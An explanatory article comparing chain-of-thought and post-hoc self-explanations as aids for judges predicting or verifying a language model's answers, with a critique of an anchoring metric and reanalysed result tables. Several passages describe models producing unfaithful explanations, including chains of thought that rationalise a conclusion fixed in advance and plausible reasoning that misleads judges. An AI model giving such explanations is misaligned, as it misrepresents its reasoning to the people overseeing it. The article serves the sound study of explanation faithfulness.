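# Do a model's explanations help a judge move away from its wrong answer? Chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations compared

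## What are the two kinds of explanation, and what is the judge asked to do?

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. It can answer a question with or without giving reasons. A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. People read self-explanations to decide how much to rely on an answer, and developers now also have other language models do the same.

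A model can give reasons for a wrong answer as well as a right one. Those reasons might help a reader move away from the wrong answer, or they might make the reader stick with it. Several research groups have tested this with people and with language models as the reader, or judge. The most directly relevant experiment, by Hong and Roth (2026) in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed judges a model's answer to one yes/no question and asked them what the model would answer to a related one. It used two kinds of self-explanation, which differ in when the model writes them.

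### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A chain-of-thought (CoT) explanation is reasoning that the model writes before it gives its answer. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that it writes afterwards. Since each piece of text depends only on what precedes it, the order settles what can influence what. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes each order as two draws from a probability distribution. With *x* for the question, *e* for the explanation and *a* for the answer, they are:

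- CoT: draw *e* from *p*(*e* | *x*), then *a* from *p*(*a* | *x*, *e*).
- Post-hoc: draw *a* from *p*(*a* | *x*), then *e* from *p*(*e* | *x*, *a*).

With a chain of thought, the model's answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer, so it cannot affect that answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to make models more accurate, and that reading it for insight into the model came later as a second use.

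In practice, the two kinds of explanation differ by a line or two of instructions. Hong and Roth told the model either to reason step by step and finish with yes or no, or to answer yes or no first and then justify the answer. Comparing the two is harder if the model answers differently under each instruction, because the explanations then support different answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, avoided this by taking a single answer that a model had produced along with a chain of thought, and having the model write a new justification of that answer without access to the earlier reasoning.

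Chain-of-thought (CoT) and post-hoc explanations are both self-explanations, meaning that the model writes them itself. Later in the year, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared both with feature attributions, which the model does not write. A separate procedure perturbs the input, identifies the parts that mattered most to the output, and inserts them into a template sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". If self-explanations beat attributions or no explanation, that would not show whether CoT beats post-hoc explanations.

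### Predicting, verifying and answering

"Correcting a wrong answer" can mean three different things, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Someone asks a model whether a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. The model answers no, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs 0.1 g and a pea 1 g. The model compares the two figures correctly, but its answer is wrong because even the smallest hummingbird weighs about 2 g, twenty times the model's figure. The example applies to both kinds of explanation, since the explanation could come before or after the answer.

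The judge sees this starter question and the model's answer, and must predict how the model will answer a follow-up question: is a hummingbird heavier than a grain of rice, which weighs 0.03 g? A judge who sees only the "no" can gather that the model treats hummingbirds as very light, but not how light, and could reasonably guess "no" again. The explanation gives the weight as 0.1 g. Since that is more than 0.03 g, the judge should now expect "yes", and has moved away from the model's original answer.

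The score doesn't depend on whether "yes" is true. If the follow-up used a half-gram paper clip instead of the rice, a model that works from 0.1 g would answer "no", so "no" would be the right prediction even though a real hummingbird is heavier than the clip. If the follow-up only paraphrased the starter question, as in "Does a hummingbird weigh more than a pea?", the right prediction would be that the model repeats its mistake, and a judge who knows about birds and says "yes" would fail the task. Hong and Roth told their human participants to guess the robot's answer rather than give their own opinion, even where they thought the robot unreasonable. On follow-ups that nearly paraphrased the starter question, many participants predicted correctly without any explanation by assuming that the model would answer the same way again.

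Hong and Roth use "flip-back" for a judge's move away from an original answer that was wrong. Such a move is a good prediction in the grain of rice example but a bad one in the paraphrase example.

**Verification.** Here the judge sees the question and the model's answer and must accept or reject the answer. In the hummingbird example, the judge should reject it. Unlike a bare "no", the explanation gives the judge a specific claim to look up, the 0.1 g figure. But the conclusion does follow from the figures, and a judge who doesn't know what a hummingbird weighs may take that as a reason to accept the answer. To isolate the explanation's effect, Cai and colleagues showed machine judges an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, and varied only the explanation. The judges had no reference answer and chose among four verdicts, from definitely incorrect to definitely correct.

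The judge may instead have to **answer** the starter question, with the model's answer and explanation as advice. The right answer is "yes". A judge who sees the 0.1 g figure and remembers that hummingbirds weigh a few grams has a specific reason to disagree with the model.

Verifying an answer and giving one are different tasks, although they are nearly the same for a yes/no question, where a judge who rejects "no" is committed to "yes". Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, gave a language model a set of passages, a candidate answer and a rationale, and asked it to give its own final answer and to judge whether the candidate had support. They then corrupted only the rationale, for instance by swapping a name or a date. Across 400 questions from three datasets, with a prompt that told the judge to check the rationale, the corruption changed the judgment of support in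 34–55% of cases but the final answer in only 2–30%. With a prompt that did not mention checking the rationale, the judgment of support still changed in 10–22% of cases.

This is partly because a verdict on an answer with reasons attached covers both the answer and the reasons. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on 100 of the questions, the judge still marked the answer as supported in 84–90% of the corrupted cases, but passed the answer and rationale together in only 9–12%. Suppose a model correctly answers that the hummingbird is heavier, but bases this on a false weight of 50 g. A judge could reasonably reject that output and still answer "yes". So when an experiment reports that judges rejected more, they may have been rejecting the reasons rather than the answers.

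Sun lists much the same three goals for explanations: predicting what a model will do, accepting or rejecting its recommendations appropriately, and making better decisions with its help. An explanation can help with one of these and not another. The 0.1 g figure helps any predictor who can do the arithmetic, but it helps a verifier only if they know or can find out what hummingbirds weigh.

### Where the prediction test came from

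The idea of testing an explanation by prediction is older than chatbots that explain themselves. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that researchers mostly judged explanations by feel, and proposed several experiments instead. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say how the input would have to change for the model to give some other output.

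Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual test by editing the input themselves and asking people to predict the model's new output. This was easier to run at scale than collecting people's own suggested edits, and later work kept this form. Their subjects were 32 undergraduates, and the explanations were not self-explanations but came from algorithms applied to small classifiers of film reviews and census records. Their precautions also apply to self-explanations. They first measured people's accuracy without explanations, so that only the improvement counted. They also balanced the items between cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, because otherwise a person who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would score well whenever the model was accurate.

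Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the test to free-text explanations written by language models. A language model wrote the follow-up questions, and the judge had to work out which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The judge could use ordinary knowledge to fill gaps but had to stick to the model's claims wherever they were relevant. Their instructions for machine judges include a worked example similar to the hummingbird one, in which a robot has said that an elephant weighs about one pound. The judge should conclude that the robot will say an elephant could not defeat a tiger.

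A judge that knows the right answers can often predict an accurate model's answers without help. Hase and Bansal addressed this problem by balancing, but it returns with strong machine judges. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had a language model generate follow-ups and kept only those on which the judge and the model being explained disagreed about the correct answer. The judge then had to rely on the chain of thought to make sense of what the model did.

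### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that earlier work often conflated. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. It can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincingly an explanation supports the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

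If the model reached its "no" by comparing 0.1 with 1, its explanation is faithful, even though it is wrong about hummingbirds and would not convince an ornithologist. If the "no" instead came from a loose association between hummingbirds and tininess, and the model did not use the figures, the same explanation is unfaithful. Most readers would find it equally convincing in both cases, since the words are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness.

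Authors use "plausible" in different ways. Chen and colleagues had people rate an explanation's factual correctness along with its logical coherence, so the 0.1 g would count against the hummingbird explanation. Cai and colleagues use the word only for how the text reads as a rationale, and in that sense the explanation is plausible.

Prediction, unlike verification, depends on the explanation being faithful, or nearly so. If the 0.1 g had nothing to do with the model's "no", a judge who uses it to predict the answer about rice may well be wrong. A verifier can still reject the figure because it is false, wherever it came from. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, and explained that Moroccans do not commonly eat pork for religious reasons. It then denied that it is hard to find pork belly there. The explanation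 was coherent and its background facts were correct, but a reader who relied on it would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a judge's better performance does not show that an explanation was faithful, at least where the judge is deciding whether to trust an answer. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the punctuation unconvincing, distrust those outputs and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Success at prediction is somewhat better evidence of faithfulness, since the judge has to get the model's behaviour right and not just its reliability. Even so, Hong and Roth say they do not claim that the explanations that help their judges are faithful.

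### Why reasoning first might tell a judge more

Chen and colleagues conjectured that CoT explanations would support better predictions than post-hoc ones, though their own results showed no clear difference. They based the conjecture on the order of writing. When a model reasons first, the figures 0.1 and 1 are already in the text as it computes its "no", so they can shape that answer. If it answers first, it can justify the "no" with any figures that fit. The conjecture was sensible, since reasoning that helped produce one answer should be a better guide to the next.

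A chain of thought can shape the model's answer, but it may not. Hase and Potts describe chains of thought that interpret the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seems settled in advance. Such reasoning is post-hoc even though it comes before the answer. A justification written afterwards may also reflect what produced the answer, since the same model writes both. If the model has somehow learned that hummingbirds weigh 0.1 g, that figure may determine its answer about rice and also appear in the justification.

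The conjecture also concerns only prediction. A verifier needs a false statement that it can recognise as false, such as "0.1 g", and the model can write that statement before or after its answer.

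## How is a judge's tendency to repeat a wrong answer measured?

Chen and colleagues tested judges' predictions only with the explanation shown, so they could not tell what the judges would have predicted without it. Hong and Roth used the same dataset and adapted the prompts, but had each judge predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. They also counted how often the judge's prediction repeated the model's original answer, which they call anchoring.

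### The questions and the two prompts

The starter questions come from StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 short yes/no questions that depend on facts the reader has to supply. For example, to answer "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the reader has to know when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. The dataset includes the correct answers, so Hong and Roth could tell which of a model's answers were wrong.

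Three models answered the questions and explained their answers: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chen and colleagues had also used, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Each model wrote one explanation of each kind per question. Both prompts required the explanation to end with the words "So the answer is", followed by yes or no.

A judge who reads either kind of explanation therefore sees the original answer twice, which should, if anything, make the judge more likely to repeat it. The post-hoc prompt also asks for an answer at the start, so a model could open with "yes", write a justification that supports "no", and close with "no". Hong and Roth do not say which answer they would have recorded in that case.

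### Seven sets of follow-up questions

Each starter question had follow-ups of seven types. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3 each wrote one set. The prompt asked for a yes/no question for which the writer could confidently guess the robot's answer from its answer to the starter question. Chen and colleagues' demonstrations for this task also showed the writer the robot's reasoning. For example, one robot reasons that the Palace of Westminster cannot tell time in the dark because it is a building and buildings cannot tell time. The follow-up question is whether the White House can tell time.

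Hong and Roth's template appears to have room only for the robot's yes or no. This makes the comparison fairer, since nobody tailored the follow-ups to one kind of explanation. But an explanation may be irrelevant to the follow-up.

The other four sets are edits of the starter question. Hong and Roth based them on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. The last column of the table gives their "label flip rate", the share of follow-ups on which the model's answer differed from its answer to the starter question.

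| Follow-up set | How it relates to the starter | Example | Model's answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | New, related question | Palace of Westminster → White House | 49.7% |
| By GPT-4 | New, related question | As above | 52.5% |
| By Llama-3.3 | New, related question | As above | 51.7% |
| Presupposition flip | GPT-4 adds an "if" clause meant to reverse the answer | Would Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan? → The same, if the sea were 4,000 metres higher | 53.4% |
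| Contextualization | Adds one or two relevant facts | Is this animal a good pet? → The same, given that it is a large wild tiger | 34.9% |
| Lexical substitution | Swaps the key term for a related one | Could a cheetah outrun a car? → Could it outrun a sports car? | 40.1% |
| Scalar adjustment | Swaps a word such as "all" for a stronger or weaker one | Do all birds fly? → Do some birds fly? | 39.7% |

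Lexical substitutions and scalar adjustments change very little of the starter question, so a judge has good reason to expect the same answer to both versions. The number of words that differ from the starter, relative to length, is about 0.2 for these changes, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for the model-written questions and more than 1.2 for the other two types.

### Two phases and a formula

The judge sees the starter question, the model's answer and the follow-up in Phase 1, and also sees the explanation in Phase 2. Hase and Bansal had used the same arrangement with people, giving them the same items in both rounds. The judges here were mainly language models, with gpt-3.5-turbo as the weaker judge and gpt-4.1 as the stronger. A small group of people also did the task.

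For each item, write *a* for the model's answer to the starter question, *g* for the correct answer to the starter question, and *ŷ* for the judge's prediction of the model's answer to the follow-up. The measure then has four steps:

1. Set *B* = 1 if *ŷ* = *a*, and *B* = 0 otherwise. So *B* is 1 whenever the judge repeats the original answer.
2. Anchoring in phase *p* is the average of *B* over the *N* items in that phase: bias(*p*) = (1/*N*) Σ *B*.
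3. Anchoring on wrong starters, bias_wrong(*p*), is the same average over only those items where *a* ≠ *g*.
4. The change is Δ = bias(2) − bias(1), and likewise for the wrong starters. A negative number means that the judge repeated the original answer less often with the explanation.

If a judge repeats the original answer on 80 of 100 wrong starters in Phase 1 and on 60 in Phase 2, the change in its repeat rate is −0.20. Most changes Hong and Roth report are negative, and they conclude that explanations are "especially helpful for correcting initially incorrect model outputs".

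The formula alone doesn't support that conclusion. The judge never gives a verdict on the starter answer, so it has not corrected that answer. The formula also leaves out the model's answer to the follow-up, so any move away from a wrong starter answer improves the judge's score, even if its new prediction is wrong.

### When repeating a wrong answer is right

Hong and Roth single out the wrong starters as cases where anchoring is "clearly undesirable". But a judge is sometimes right to predict that the model will repeat its mistake, as with the paraphrased hummingbird question.

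In one of the demonstrations from Chen and colleagues, a robot says that an Asian black bear can use chopsticks, because bears are omnivores and omnivores can use chopsticks. The judge must predict whether the robot will say that pigs can too. Pigs are also omnivores, so the right prediction is "yes", but a judge might notice that the explanation is absurd and predict "no". The anchoring score would then improve because the judge didn't repeat the wrong answer, even though its prediction was wrong. Without the explanation, the judge might well have repeated the "yes" and been right.

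Such cases are probably common, because the label flip rates show that the model's answer changed on only 35 to 53% of follow-ups, depending on the set. A judge who always repeated the original answer would therefore have been right 47 to 65% of the time. Hase and Bansal had guarded against this by choosing edited inputs so that the model's output stayed the same exactly half the time, which made always repeating the answer no better than chance. Hong and Roth do not describe any such balancing. Even the presupposition flips, which GPT-4 wrote to reverse the answer, reversed the model's answer only slightly more than half the time.

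These rates cover all starters, right and wrong together, and what matters here is how often the model repeated a *wrong* answer. Hong and Roth do not report that, but a rough estimate is possible. Next to each rate in the table they give a second one, labelled "gold", which presumably compares the model's follow-up answer with the correct answer to the starter. Where the starter answer was right, the two comparisons are the same. Where it was wrong they are opposites, since there are only two possible answers. So if *w* is the share of starters that the model got wrong, and *r* is the share of those on which it then repeated its answer:

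gold rate − label flip rate = *w* × (2*r* − 1)

For presupposition flips, the gold rate is 62.9%, which is 9.5 points above the label flip rate. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got about 24% of StrategyQA questions wrong. If the share of wrong answers, *w*, was similar here, the models repeated about 70% of their wrong answers on presupposition flips. The same calculation gives about 60% for lexical substitutions, 58% for scalar adjustments and close to half for the other four sets. These are estimates from rounded averages, but they make it hard to argue that repeating a wrong answer is generally a mistake.

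The high figure for presupposition flips probably comes from how GPT-4 was prompted to write the follow-up questions. It was prompted to reverse the "original answer", which in the Mount Fuji example is the correct answer, "yes". The follow-up raises the sea by 4,000 metres, which makes "no" correct. If a model had wrongly said at first that Mount Fuji would not stick out of the sea, it underestimated the mountain and will presumably say "no" again, so the judge should predict "no". If GPT-4 was always given the correct answer, then whenever the model got the starter question wrong, GPT-4 was writing a follow-up whose correct answer matched the model's original mistake.

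The anchoring score reveals little about the quality of the judge's predictions. In an invented example, a model answers 100 starter questions wrongly. On the follow-ups, it repeats its answer 60 times and changes it 40 times. The judge predicts a repeat 80 times in Phase 1 and 60 times in Phase 2, when it has the explanations. The table shows two ways those 60 predictions could be split between right and wrong.

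| | Judge repeats, model repeated (of 60) | Judge repeats, model changed (of 40) | Anchoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 55 | 25 | 0.80 | 70% |
| Phase 2, helpful explanations | 52 | 8 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Phase 2, misleading explanations | 38 | 22 | 0.60 | 56% |

The judge is right when it predicts a repeat and the model repeats, or predicts a change and the model changes. In Phase 1, it gets 55 + 15 = 70 predictions right. With helpful explanations, the judge drops 17 wrong predictions of a repeat and 3 correct ones, and gets 52 + 32 = 84 right. With misleading explanations, it drops 17 correct predictions of a repeat and 3 wrong ones, and gets 38 + 18 = 56 right. Anchoring falls by 0.20 in both cases. If the judge drops predictions of a repeat and adds none, its accuracy rises when most of the dropped predictions were wrong and falls when most were correct.

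Hong and Roth also report that explanations raised accuracy for both machine judges, which counts against the worst reading. But their accuracy figures cover all the starters. If only about a quarter of the starters were wrong, explanations could have made predictions worse on those while improving them overall.

A better score would separate the cases where the model repeated its answer from those where it changed it. Hase and Potts do this in a related experiment. They add a cue to a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and a judge has to predict whether the model would answer differently without the cue. One group of cues changed the answers of the model gpt-oss-120b on only 16% of questions from a general-knowledge test. A judge who always predicted "no change" would be 84% accurate on those questions without detecting any of the changes. So Hase and Potts multiply the judge's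 accuracy on questions where the cue changed the answer by its accuracy on the rest, then take the square root (the geometric mean, or G-mean).

In the invented example, the judge in Phase 1 is right on 15 of the 40 changes and 55 of the 60 repeats, for a G-mean of 0.59. The G-mean rises to 0.83 with the helpful explanations and falls to 0.53 with the misleading ones. A judge who always repeats the original answer scores zero.

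Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, stay with accuracy, but adjust for how well the judge did without the explanation. They divide the simulation gain, meaning accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it, by the most it could have been:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 84% closes 14 of the 30 available percentage points, or 0.47 of the gap. A fall from 70% to 56% gives −0.47. Mayne and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the explanations mislead. In their later comparison with feature attributions, Hong and Roth also scored predictions against the model's actual follow-up answers and did not use the anchoring measure.

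### When the judge declines to guess

The machine judges could decline to predict. Chen and colleagues instructed a judge to reply that it cannot guess if it finds that the robot's response does not help with the follow-up question. For example, a robot says that Marco Rubio has no close relationship with Allah because he is a Christian, and the follow-up question is whether Barack Obama is a Christian. The response contains nothing about Obama, so the judge should abstain.

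Hong and Roth kept the option to abstain and report three figures for each condition. The guess rate is the share of items on which the judge made a guess, selective accuracy is its accuracy on those items, and overall accuracy counts every abstention as wrong. The difference matters because judges abstained far more often without the explanation. When the weaker judge predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written, it guessed on 57% of items in Phase 1, without explanations, and on 91% with chain-of-thought explanations. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mostly because it guessed more often, while its selective accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

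The formulas for the anchoring measure cover only predictions of yes or no, and Hong and Roth do not say how they treated abstentions. They could have dropped them or kept them in the total as cases where the judge did not repeat the answer. The choice can reverse the result, as another invented example shows.

In another example with 100 wrong starters, the judge guesses on 60 in Phase 1 and repeats the original answer on 48. In Phase 2 it keeps all 60 predictions, and the explanations lead it to guess on 30 more, of which it repeats the original answer on 15. Although the judge has changed none of its earlier predictions, anchoring falls from 0.80 (48/60) to 0.70 (63/90) if abstentions are excluded, and rises from 0.48 (48/100) to 0.63 (63/100) if they are counted in the total.

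If Hong and Roth dropped the abstentions, a fall in anchoring may come from a change in which questions the judge answered. Such a change is quite likely. A judge that sees only a bare "no" will tend to guess when the follow-up closely resembles the starter, and it will usually repeat the "no" there. An explanation lets it also guess on less similar questions, where it has less reason to repeat the "no".

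How they handled abstentions is also unclear from their accuracy figures. For lexical substitutions and GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, the weaker judge guessed on 33.2% of items in Phase 1 but has an overall accuracy of 35.8%. If every abstention counted as wrong, accuracy could not be higher than the share of items the judge guessed on. The stronger judge's Phase 2 figures for the same condition have the same problem, with guesses on 52.8% of items and an accuracy of 56.1%.

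Hase and Bansal made people predict on every item, reasoning that free abstention favours explanations that apply to only a few cases. Because people must guess in both phases, each Phase 2 prediction has a Phase 1 counterpart, and anchoring can fall only if people change their predictions.

### Two prompts, two sets of wrong answers

Comparing CoT with post-hoc explanations raises another difficulty. Each of Hong and Roth's prompts has the model answer the question again, although they describe their method as if both kinds of explanation were collected for a single answer. If the two answers differ, the wrong starters for one kind of explanation are not the same as those for the other.

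One StrategyQA question is whether hydrogen's atomic number squared exceeds the number of Spice Girls. A model that has to answer immediately might say yes. If it reasons first, it will probably write that the atomic number is 1, that 1 squared is 1 and that there are five Spice Girls, and correctly answer no. The question would then count among the cases that start with a wrong answer for post-hoc explanations, but not for chain-of-thought ones. The post-hoc explanation would also have to justify an answer that simple arithmetic refutes, and a judge might abandon such an answer more readily than most. If anchoring fell further with post-hoc explanations, the reason might be that this group contained mistakes that were easier to spot.

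The Phase 1 results suggest that the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. The judge sees no explanation in Phase 1, so it should do about equally well in both conditions if the questions, answers and follow-ups are the same. Sometimes it did. For example, on the follow-ups by GPT-3.5, the stronger judge guessed at GPT-4's answers 59.1% of the time in the CoT condition and 59.2% in the post-hoc condition. On scalar adjustments, however, it guessed 39.2% of the time in one condition and 65.0% in the other, with overall accuracy of 32.9% and 55.3%. Random variation in the judge's replies is unlikely to produce gaps this large. The conditions may have used different answers, different items or both.

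Subtracting Phase 1 from Phase 2 removes only part of this difference, because a judge that starts from a different level, on different questions, may respond differently to an explanation. To address this, a study could compare the two kinds of explanation only on questions that the model got wrong under both prompts. It could also have both explanations support the same answer, as Cai and colleagues did.

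## Did explanations reduce that tendency, and did the kind matter?

In most of Hong and Roth's conditions, the machine judges repeated the model's original answer less often when they had an explanation. Hong and Roth report larger reductions when that answer was wrong, and no clear advantage for chain-of-thought over post-hoc explanations.

The general decrease is well supported. The larger decrease on wrong answers is clear for GPT-4's explanations, but it disappears for the other two models' explanations when the stronger judge reads them. Post-hoc explanations do better than CoT more often than the reverse, but not consistently enough to establish which kind is better.

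### GPT-4's explanations

The table shows the change in anchoring on questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Negative values mean the judge repeated the wrong answer less often with the explanation. The last row is the plain average of the seven sets.

| Follow-up set | Weaker judge, CoT | Weaker judge, post-hoc | Stronger judge, CoT | Stronger judge, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | −0.209 | −0.241 | −0.241 | −0.254 |
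| By GPT-4 | −0.224 | −0.304 | −0.201 | −0.295 |
| By Llama-3.3 | −0.229 | −0.284 | −0.225 | −0.290 |
| Presupposition flip | −0.017 | +0.013 | −0.014 | −0.022 |
| Contextualization | −0.047 | −0.026 | −0.084 | −0.104 |
| Lexical substitution | −0.073 | −0.095 | −0.073 | −0.149 |
| Scalar adjustment | −0.076 | −0.042 | −0.010 | −0.079 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.140 | −0.121 | −0.170 |

Anchoring fell in 27 of the 28 cases, but the size of the drop depended heavily on who wrote the follow-up. Anchoring fell by 0.20 to 0.30 on the three model-written sets, while 14 of the 16 changes on the other four sets were smaller than 0.10. The average drop would have been 0.22 to 0.28 in an experiment with only model-written follow-ups, and 0.04 to 0.09 in one with only edited questions.

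A small change is reasonable for lexical substitutions and scalar adjustments because, by the earlier estimate, the models repeated about 60% of their wrong answers on these two types.

For the presupposition flips, the weaker judge's anchoring on all starters, right and wrong together, fell by 0.195 with CoT and 0.237 with post-hoc explanations, the largest overall falls for GPT-4. Its anchoring on the wrong starters hardly changed, so nearly all of the fall must have come from starters that GPT-4 had answered correctly. If GPT-4 got about 24% of the questions wrong, as Chen and colleagues found, anchoring on the correct ones fell by roughly 0.25 and 0.32.

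This is the reverse of what Hong and Roth emphasise, but it may be good judging. On presupposition flips, the models seem to have repeated about 70% of their wrong answers and only about 40% of their right ones, so a judge that stops repeating the right answers but keeps repeating the wrong ones matches what the models did.

On the model-written sets, the models repeated about half of their wrong answers. Whether a fall of 0.25 in the judge's repetition rate is an improvement there depends on where the judge started. If it went from repeating 75% of wrong answers to 50%, it ended up matching the model's rate. If it went from 50% to 25%, it started at the model's rate and ended up below it. Hong and Roth report only the changes, not the starting levels, so either is possible.

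### Did the judges really change their predictions?

Some of the fall in anchoring could come from additional guesses rather than changed predictions. We can use the guess rates to put a limit on this effect. Suppose that Hong and Roth excluded abstentions from the calculation, that a judge kept every prediction it had made without the explanation, and that all its additional guesses differed from the original answer. Suppose also that it guessed about as often on wrong starters as on the rest.

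With GPT-4's chains of thought and follow-ups, the share of items on which the weaker judge guessed rose from 57% to 91%. The additional guesses alone could have reduced its anchoring by up to 0.38. Its anchoring fell by 0.224, so the additional guesses could explain the entire fall, even if the judge revised none of its answers.

The stronger judge guessed on 77% of the same items without the explanation and 92% with it. The additional guesses could have lowered its anchoring by at most 0.16, but anchoring fell by 0.201. With post-hoc explanations, the limit was 0.18 and the fall was 0.295. So the stronger judge must have dropped some of its earlier predictions. If Hong and Roth instead counted abstentions as not repeating the answer, additional guesses could only have raised anchoring, and the falls would reflect changed predictions for both judges.

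Contextualization offers a cleaner test because abstentions can have had little effect there. The stronger judge guessed on 96.3% and 96.7% of items in the two phases of the CoT condition, and on 95.5% and 97.0% in the post-hoc condition. Its anchoring on GPT-4's wrong answers fell by 0.084 with CoT and 0.104 with post-hoc explanations, while its overall accuracy rose by 0.010 and 0.018. Only about a quarter of the starters were wrong, so a change of 0.084 on those starters amounts to about 0.02 across the whole set. The accuracy gains were about half that size or more, which suggests that most of the changed predictions were improvements.

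That is probably the paper's best evidence for a real flip-back effect, though the effect is much smaller than the 0.20 to 0.30 seen on the model-written sets.

### The other two models

Hong and Roth report the results for GPT-3.5's and Llama-3.3's explanations in an appendix and write that the patterns "mirror those observed for GPT-4". The next table shows the changes averaged over the seven follow-up sets, for all starters and for wrong starters only.

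| Model explained | Judge | CoT, all | CoT, wrong only | Post-hoc, all | Post-hoc, wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Weaker | −0.054 | −0.125 | −0.065 | −0.140 |
| GPT-4 | Stronger | −0.060 | −0.121 | −0.075 | −0.170 |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | −0.061 | −0.088 | −0.061 | −0.085 |
| GPT-3.5 | Stronger | Unreliable | Unreliable | −0.052 | +0.001 |
| Llama-3.3 | Weaker | −0.056 | −0.062 | −0.084 | −0.160 |
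| Llama-3.3 | Stronger | −0.051 | −0.026 | −0.073 | +0.016 |

In the columns for all starters, every reliable average lies between −0.05 and −0.09, whichever model wrote the explanations and whichever judge read them. This is good evidence that explanations generally make a machine judge less likely to repeat the original answer.

For GPT-3.5 and Llama, the results on wrong starters differ from GPT-4's. With the weaker judge, anchoring fell more on wrong starters than overall for both models, though the difference is negligible for Llama's chains of thought. With the stronger judge, it fell less on wrong starters than overall. Post-hoc explanations from GPT-3.5 did not change anchoring on wrong starters, and those from Llama raised it slightly. In both cases anchoring still fell across all starters, so the stronger judge was moving away from the models' right answers but not their wrong ones.

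Contextualization, the cleaner test, gives the same result. The stronger judge's anchoring on wrong answers rose by 0.024 with GPT-3.5's post-hoc explanations, by 0.008 with Llama's CoT explanations, and by 0.033 with Llama's post-hoc explanations.

The entry marked unreliable is probably a copying error. It should hold the stronger judge's results for GPT-3.5's chains of thought, but for six of the seven follow-up sets, both figures match GPT-4's to three decimal places. The seventh pair, for Llama's follow-ups, is identical to the weaker judge's pair for GPT-3.5. Twelve matches with GPT-4's figures could hardly happen by chance. The accuracy figures for the same condition differ between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Hong and Roth seem to have run the condition but entered the wrong numbers.

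The error matters because it is in the only block of the stronger judge's appendix results with large falls on wrong starters, including −0.241 and −0.201 for two of the model-written sets. In the rest of the appendix, the stronger judge does not move away from wrong answers by more than 0.053 on any set. No corrected version seems to have appeared, and Hong and Roth cite the original preprint in their later paper without mentioning a problem.

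It's unclear why GPT-4's explanations would work on the stronger judge when the other two models' did not. GPT-4 may explain its mistakes in a way that makes its beliefs easier to extrapolate. It may also make different mistakes from the other two models, on questions where a capable judge needs the explanation to see what went wrong. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because the judges never saw two models' explanations for the same errors.

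### Which kind reduced anchoring more?

Excluding the unreliable entry leaves five comparisons between the two kinds of explanation on wrong starters. Post-hoc explanations reduced anchoring more than CoT in three of them, by 0.015 for GPT-4 with the weaker judge, 0.049 for GPT-4 with the stronger judge, and 0.098 for Llama with the weaker judge. The two tied for GPT-3.5 with the weaker judge. CoT reduced anchoring more for Llama with the stronger judge, by 0.042.

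Hong and Roth report no significance test or margins of error for these differences. If they used all 2,780 StrategyQA questions and a model got 24% of them wrong, each condition would include about 670 initially wrong answers. By a rough calculation, the difference between the CoT change and the post-hoc change for a single follow-up set would then have a standard error of up to about 0.04, or somewhat more if they dropped abstentions. Gaps below about 0.08 could easily be due to chance.

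Most of the gaps for GPT-4 are smaller than that. All six gaps on the model-written sets favour post-hoc explanations, by 0.013 to 0.094. This is suggestive, but the six are not independent, because both judges read explanations of the same answers and the three sets of follow-ups share their starter questions.

The gap for Llama with the weaker judge is too large for chance. It comes entirely from the model-written sets:

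| Follow-up set | Weaker judge, CoT | Weaker judge, post-hoc | Stronger judge, CoT | Stronger judge, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By GPT-3.5 | −0.077 | −0.292 | −0.035 | +0.028 |
| By GPT-4 | −0.013 | −0.283 | −0.041 | +0.039 |
| By Llama-3.3 | −0.086 | −0.321 | −0.039 | +0.040 |

The stronger judge did not benefit from Llama's post-hoc explanations as the weaker one did. Its anchoring rose a little with them and fell a little with the chains of thought, which suggests that the post-hoc explanations were not simply better at exposing Llama's mistakes. The weaker judge's guess rates also don't support the idea that it abstained on many of these items without an explanation and that the post-hoc text prompted it to guess. On Llama's own follow-ups, those rates rose by almost the same amount with either kind of explanation (0.374 and 0.379).

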